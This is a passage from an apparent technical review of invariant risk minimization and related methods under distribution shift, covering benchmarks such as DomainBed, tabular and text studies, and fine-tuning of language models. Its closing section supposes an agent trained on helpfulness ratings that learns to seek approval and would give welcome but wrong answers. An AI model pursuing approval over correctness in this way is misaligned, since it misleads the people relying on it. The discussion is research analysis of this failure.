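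A classifier with such a guarantee can help check others. If the first classifier is wrong for at most 10% of target patients and a second disagrees with it on 40%, the second must be wrong for at least 30%. Wu and colleagues use conditionally invariant features to derive such lower bounds on a classifier's target error without target labels.

IW-CIP does not solve the smoking problem. Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Smokers then make up 71% of cancer patients at a hospital where 20% of all patients smoke, and 91% at one where 50% smoke. Because the distribution of smoking given the label differs between the hospitals, CIP would discard smoking, while IRM and WRI could keep it. If instead the disease rate changes but the distribution of a symptom given the disease is fixed, CIP can keep the symptom but IRM's condition fails. An analyst therefore has to know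 something about the causal direction before choosing between CIP and IRM.

### How much data ERM and IRM need

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare the number of examples that ERM and IRM need to find the best predictor based on stable features. They choose among H candidate predictors and allow a failure probability δ. Under pure covariate shift, ERM comes within ν of the lowest possible risk if the number of examples exceeds

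(8L² / ν²) log(2H / δ),

where L is a bound on the loss. For IRM, 2H becomes 4H, and the sample must also exceed a second threshold that does not depend on H. With many candidates the first requirement dominates, and the two methods need nearly the same amount of data. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the difference is about 4%.

The methods differ when a confounder links some inputs to the label or when some inputs are effects of the label. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, ERM then converges to the wrong predictor however much data it has. IRM gets within a distance √ε of the right coefficients with a sample proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated size of the penalty, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. The number of environments needed grows in proportion to n^p for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p, so 20 inputs with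 squared terms require on the order of 400 environments.

These results assume that the variance of Y given the stable features is the same for every value of those features and in every environment, so they do not contradict Wong and colleagues' finding that IRM needs more data when the stable features shift and Y is noisier at some of their values than at others.

Experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images, agreed with the theory. When the colour came from selective sampling that left p(y | x) unchanged, neither IRM nor ERM was consistently better. IRM clearly beat ERM when the colour depended on the label, as in the original version. In a confounded version, the colour depended on whether the experimenters had flipped the label. IRM's error was then 45% and ERM's was 70%, but random guessing would have given 50%.

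## Results on real data

In most experiments where invariant methods did well, the researchers had created the spurious feature themselves. On data without an artificial spurious feature, ordinary training has been hard to beat.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, under equal conditions. Earlier results were hard to compare because papers had used different networks, data sets and amounts of tuning. The new test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image data sets. Two are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. The other five are more realistic. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

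Each environment served in turn as the target while the methods trained on the others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, for every method. They ran the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy in the target environment and IRM averaged 66.0%. Most of the gap came from DomainNet, where ERM scored 41.2% and IRM scored 35.7%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point, however the settings were chosen.

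ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the collections. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5%, compared with an earlier best of 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM improved because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and more careful tuning. The result suggests that the earlier papers compared their methods with weak versions of ERM, but it doesn't refute them, because the same changes could help other methods too.

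DomainBed is also a limited test of invariance. Except in Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not the correct label for a given image. For example, a cartoon of a dog is still labelled "dog". This is close to covariate shift, where IRM has no clear advantage over ERM.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Target labels would make it easy to choose IRM's penalty weight, but IRM is meant to work without them. DomainBed includes two substitutes for validation on the target, along with target validation for comparison. The table gives average target accuracies (%).

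| Source of the validation data | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, other six | IRM, other six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| A whole training environment, held out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| The target environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST varies by up to 34 points depending on the validation data. When the validation data come from the training environments, all nine methods score within half a point of each other.

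Colour predicts the labels better than the digit does in the training environments, so a model that uses colour scores better in validation there. An analyst who uses this validation to choose the penalty weight will tend to pick one too small to have any effect, which makes IRM equivalent to ERM.

Validating on a held-out environment should be better in principle, because it tests the model under a shift. But Colored MNIST has only three environments. If one is the target and another is used for validation, only one remains for training, and IRM can't detect unstable features from a single environment.

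Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing the settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and needs its own assumption about how the target relates to the training data. They consider a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings. They accept results that use target validation if researchers label them clearly and limit access to the target. DomainBed allows each method 20 evaluations on the target, one for each combination of settings, and doesn't allow early stopping.

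### Causal features and all features

Tabular data allow a more direct test of invariance, because people can judge from a column's meaning whether it is a cause of the label. Nastl and Hardt ran this test on 16 prediction tasks in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). According to Reddy and colleagues, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features into causes of the label, arguable causes, effects of the label and other features. Models that used all the features did better than models restricted to causes or arguable causes, both on data like the training data and in new environments.

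This is awkward for the causal argument behind IRM, which predicts that non-causal features help in the training environments and do harm elsewhere.

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight tabular data sets, with tasks such as predicting hospital readmission, income and food stamp receipt. The table gives average accuracy (%) in new environments. XGBoost and the neural network are trained by ERM.

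| | Causes only | Causes and arguable causes | All features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguable causes. Adding the remaining features changes XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.3 points and slightly lowers the neural network's. The strict set contains only features whose influence on the label is well established, so it probably leaves out some real causes. These results are therefore better evidence for keeping doubtful causes than for keeping features that clearly are not causes.

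IRM and V-REx did poorly with every set of features. However, their results are averages over five random choices of settings, without tuning, and both methods depend heavily on the penalty weight. With all the features, IRM's accuracy was only 71% even on data like the training data, compared with 84% for the neural network. A badly chosen penalty weight could explain much of that gap.

### Hidden confounding as an explanation

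Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ERM with all features to hidden confounders. When the distribution of a confounder U shifts, the relation between the label and even its true causes is unstable. Restricting the model to causes removes features that carry information about U, and the remaining features are still unstable. For example, if a dataset used to predict employment lacks education, household internet access could partly stand in for it, even if internet access has no effect on employment.

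In their simulation of Simpson's paradox, Y rises with X in every environment, but ERM learned a falling line. IRM, V-REx and a method that minimises the worst training risk made a similar mistake. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, corrected the direction of the line. Adding a recorded variable that carries information about U improved the predictions further.

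A simplified version shows why the summary statistics help. Let U have a single value in each environment, let X be U plus noise, and let Y = X − 3U. Within an environment, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X. Between environments, an increase of 1 in the average of X comes with an increase of 1 in U, so the average of Y falls by 2. If the environments are far apart, a line fitted to the pooled data has a slope close to −2. But the environment's average x̄ is almost equal to U, so a regression on both X and x̄ finds

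Y ≈ X − 3x̄,

which is right in every environment. To use this in a new environment, one needs enough unlabelled inputs to compute x̄. The relation between x̄ and U must also be the same there. If a hospital recalibrates its equipment, x̄ changes but U does not, and the correction makes the predictions worse.

In a further simulation, adding more proxies for U steadily reduced the error, which fits the results on bridge functions. Unlike the bridge-function approach, the method of Reddy and colleagues simply adds the proxies to the inputs. As in the two-hospital example, p(y | x, w) can still change with the mix of groups when W is a noisy proxy, so adding proxies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

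They also give a theorem to support learning a separate relation for each environment. It implies that the inputs carry as much information about the label in the pooled data as they do within the environments, which is not true in general. If everyone at one hospital has the disease and tests positive, and everyone at the other is healthy and tests negative, the test identifies the disease perfectly in the pooled data but adds nothing once the hospital is known. The proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only when the two amounts of information are equal.

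### Measuring the shift in real tables

Reddy and colleagues checked whether real data look like this by measuring the shifts in their eight data sets with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If E is the environment, I(X; E) measures the shift in the inputs, and I(Y; E | X) measures concept shift, because it is zero when p(y | x) is the same in every environment. All the measures were above zero in all eight data sets. Concept shift appeared to be by far the largest, at about 2 in seven of them, while the shift in the inputs was between 0.02 and 0.31.

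The concept-shift figures cannot be right, however. The labels are binary, and a binary label has at most one bit of uncertainty to remove. The figures also violate the chain rule,

I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y).

For hospital readmission, the left side is 0.097 + 2.032 = 2.129 and the right side is 0.068 + 0.107 = 0.175. If the other three estimates are correct, the concept shift for readmission is 0.078. The same calculation gives values from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health insurance. In three of the eight data sets, the recalculated concept shift is still larger than the shift in the inputs. So there is some evidence of concept shift, but much less than the published figures suggest.

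Even accurate figures would not show that a hidden confounder was responsible. Reddy and colleagues point out that US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. These rules change p(y | x) directly. If every state has its own rules, treating them as a hidden variable violates overlap, because the target's value never occurs in the source. The paper takes its examples of specific confounders, such as state economic policies, from suggestions by the language model GPT-4o rather than from measurements.

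### Whether the benchmarks contain strong reversals

One possible defence of invariant methods is that these benchmarks rarely include the large changes in the relation between spurious features and the label that the methods are designed for. A spurious feature usually remains useful if its relation to the label weakens only a little, so a model that uses every feature should perform best on a benchmark with no larger changes.

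The tabular benchmarks may contain few features that could reverse in this way. In both the linear example for IRM and Colored MNIST, the spurious features were effects of the label. According to Reddy and colleagues, the features cause the label in 11 of the 16 tabular data sets, and the other five contain far fewer effects of the label than causes.

Research on text gives the reply some support. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, where IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training. They also cite a study of predicting whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of writing, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. This suggests a further problem, which is that natural groupings may not reveal the shortcut during training. In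 that case, IRM would not help even if the relation reversed in the target.

### Text from several sources

Some newer tests use real text from sources that really differ, and control only how strongly the source predicts the label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies provenance shift, a change in how common a label is within each source. For example, a clinic may contribute notes chosen because they mention drug abuse, then start sending all its notes. A classifier that has learned to associate the clinic's abbreviations with drug abuse will then report drug abuse too often.

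The toolkit creates such shifts by resampling. In training, about 80% of labels are positive in one source and about 20% in the other. In the target, these rates are reversed. Each source still supplies half the data, and half of all labels are still positive, so only the rates within each source change. The table gives accuracy in the worst group for three tasks, averaged over five runs.

| | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
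| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Conditional DANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Repeating rare combinations | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding common combinations | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

ERM does badly here, and the best remedy is to balance the data. One source has 200 positive and 800 negative training texts, and the other has the reverse. Keeping 200 texts for each combination of source and label discards 60% of the data but makes the source useless for predicting the label.

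IRM was unlikely to work in this test because label frequencies differ greatly between the sources, which serve as the environments, and IRM's condition generally fails under label shift. But label shift can't be the whole explanation. Conditional DANN is designed to match the sources' features *given* the label, which is the condition that Tan and colleagues derive for this problem, and it did no better than ERM.

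Even at the best stopping point in training, ERM's accuracy under the reversal stayed far below its accuracy on data like the training data. Accuracy on data like the training data also did not predict which of the five training runs would do best under the shift. The size of the shift did predict the loss of accuracy, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.97 for the three tasks. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend resampling the test data to simulate shifts of different sizes before using a classifier.

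Balancing requires knowing the source of every training text, but not of the target texts. It also discards more data when there are many sources, because the rarest combination limits how much remains. The experiments cover only two sources at a time and one direction of shift. Balancing also worked well when the variable was sex, race or genre instead of source.

### Gender and profession in biographies

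Grunenwald and colleagues found much larger gains for IRM in an experiment with a naturally occurring association between gender and profession. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies, and trained classifiers to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physicians from nurses. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test data, the association was completely reversed.

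Accuracy averaged 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM over ten pairs of professions. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where the text offers fewer other clues. For the five most similar pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 72%, and for the five least similar from 58% to 85%. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, which is still below chance.

The opposite results for IRM in the two text studies can be partly reconciled. In the biographies, one known shortcut varies clearly between the environments, as IRM requires. Grunenwald and colleagues also added 25% label noise. In Colored MNIST, IRMv1 works at that noise level but has no advantage over ERM at 10%. In their other experiments, IRM performed better as the difference between the training environments grew, though even a small difference often helped. With no difference, it behaved like ERM.

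The results on the biographies show that IRM can remove a real association from real text when the training environments are suitable. The researchers set the strength of the association by resampling, so the results do not show how often such environments occur.

### Differences between training environments

*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* proposes another explanation for ERM's good results: large differences between the training environments bring ERM closer to an invariant predictor. The evidence is entirely synthetic. On Colored MNIST, with colour disagreement rates of 10% and 20% in the training environments, ERM classified 28.3% of images correctly in the reversed environment. Raising the second rate to 50% increased this to 49.5%. Accuracy in the environment with a 10% rate fell from 83.6% to 76.3%, which also suggests that the model relied less on colour.

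A simpler explanation for this improvement is that colour was less correlated with the label on average. ERM ignores which environment an image came from, so its result depends only on the pooled data. With rates of 10% and 20%, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images. With rates of 10% and 50%, it agrees in only 70%, which is less often than the digit does (75%). Two identical environments with a rate of 30% would give exactly the same pooled distribution, so ERM should do equally well without any difference between the environments.

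IRM can use the difference between the environments. Its accuracy in the reversed environment rose from 15.2% to 57.4%, a larger increase than ERM's. The paper also gives an error bound that improves as the environments become more different. But the bound is stated for any estimator, even one that ignores its data, so it cannot explain why ERM in particular succeeds.

More varied environments can still help ERM in practice if they weaken the shortcuts on average, but data from a tenth hospital with the same misleading pattern as the other nine would not help.

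### Pretrained language models

Large language models learn from far more varied text than any of these data sets contain. Even so, experiments on smaller models suggest that large ones do not represent the stable features well enough for ordinary fine-tuning to find them.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, fine-tuned BERT to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added strings such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" to the reviews so that the named source matched the label 90% of the time in training. In the target data, this match was weaker or reversed. Their causal model assumes that the hidden variable's distribution stays the same while its influence on the inputs changes, so this is not latent shift in the sense defined earlier.

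Their method keeps a frozen copy of the original BERT beside the fine-tuned one. It learns what the two representations of a text have in common, uses this to estimate the stable content, and separately extracts surface features from the words. To make a prediction, it combines the stable content of one text with the surface features of 20 randomly chosen others and averages the results. This averaging marginalises over the surface features, so a text's own source label should have less influence. The method needs only one training environment and no target data.

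| F1 score (%) by how often the source matches the label | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen BERT with a linear classifier | 87.8 | 51.5 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Averaging weights from several points in training | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| Causal fine-tuning without the averaging over surface features | 90.0 | 52.7 | 15.1 |

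Pretraining alone gave little protection, since the classifier on top of the frozen model relied on the inserted source much more than the ordinarily fine-tuned model did. The causal method helped, and its averaging step was essential. But at the strongest shift, it beat simple weight averaging by less than two points and still scored below 50%. When the shortcut used common words such as "and" and "the", weight averaging did better than the causal method, except when Yu and colleagues made the inserted signal several times stronger. With enough training data, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared.

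Cheng et al. tested invariance methods on a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, which learned from step-by-step solutions written by GPT-4.5. Each training problem exists in four versions with the same logical structure, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. The method computes a separate gradient for each version and multiplies every component of the average gradient by

exp(−τV),

where V is the component's variance across the four versions and τ sets the strength. Components on which the versions agree pass through almost unchanged, while those on which they disagree shrink towards zero.

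Across four reasoning benchmarks, average accuracy on unfamiliar problems was 63.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, 66.7% for IRM, 67.3% for V-REx and 77.0% for the new method. Most of that gain came from the data. On the three benchmarks used to test the components separately, average accuracy was 66.2% when training on a single subject, 74.6% when training on the four versions with a plain average of the gradients, and 78.8% with the full method. The plain average is essentially ERM, and it also beat the best competing method (73.0%).

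The researchers could build such data because they knew that the logic had to stay the same and could vary everything else. For a medical record with an unrecorded confounder, nobody knows how to write the other three versions. Cheng et al. also found that such tests can easily mislead. Measured accuracy rose by about ten points when different versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and test data.

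BERT and LLaMA-2 are also several generations old, so the largest current models may behave differently. A newer model may do better if its input describes the setting, for instance by naming the hospital and its patient population, because the description acts as a proxy for the hidden variable. If the description omits the relevant details, a larger model cannot recover them from the same inputs.

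### From prediction to decisions

Hidden confounding becomes more dangerous when a model is used to choose actions. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the records omit how sick each patient was. Patients who receive the drug then die more often than those who don't, even if the drug helps them. A model that predicts deaths can correctly use the drug as a sign of higher risk as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way. But if doctors use the model to decide who gets the drug, and treat the association as an effect, they will withhold a treatment that works.

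This mistake, called causal confusion, matters for AI safety because developers train large models mostly to predict fixed datasets and then use them as agents. An agent's own actions can break the correlations it learned. More varied data does not necessarily prevent this. Even with records from more hospitals, the death rate among treated patients reflects an average of those hospitals' prescribing habits, and no single rate is right for all of them.

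Some of the resulting failures would be obvious, because the agent would perform badly. It would be more worrying if the agent remained competent but pursued something that merely accompanied the intended goal during training. For example, a system rewarded for helpful answers might learn to seek approval, if the people rating its answers usually approved of the helpful ones. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only when a wrong answer is more welcome than a right one.

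There are two reasons to expect less trouble. Models are trained on a lot of text about causes, including medical trials, and may learn that sicker patients get stronger drugs even where the records omit this. Fine-tuning a model on the results of its own actions also provides information that passive data lack, because an action chosen at random shares no hidden cause with its outcome. How far this corrects what the model learned earlier is an open question. The experiments on reviews, biographies and reasoning problems cannot answer it because they measured predictions, not the effects of decisions.
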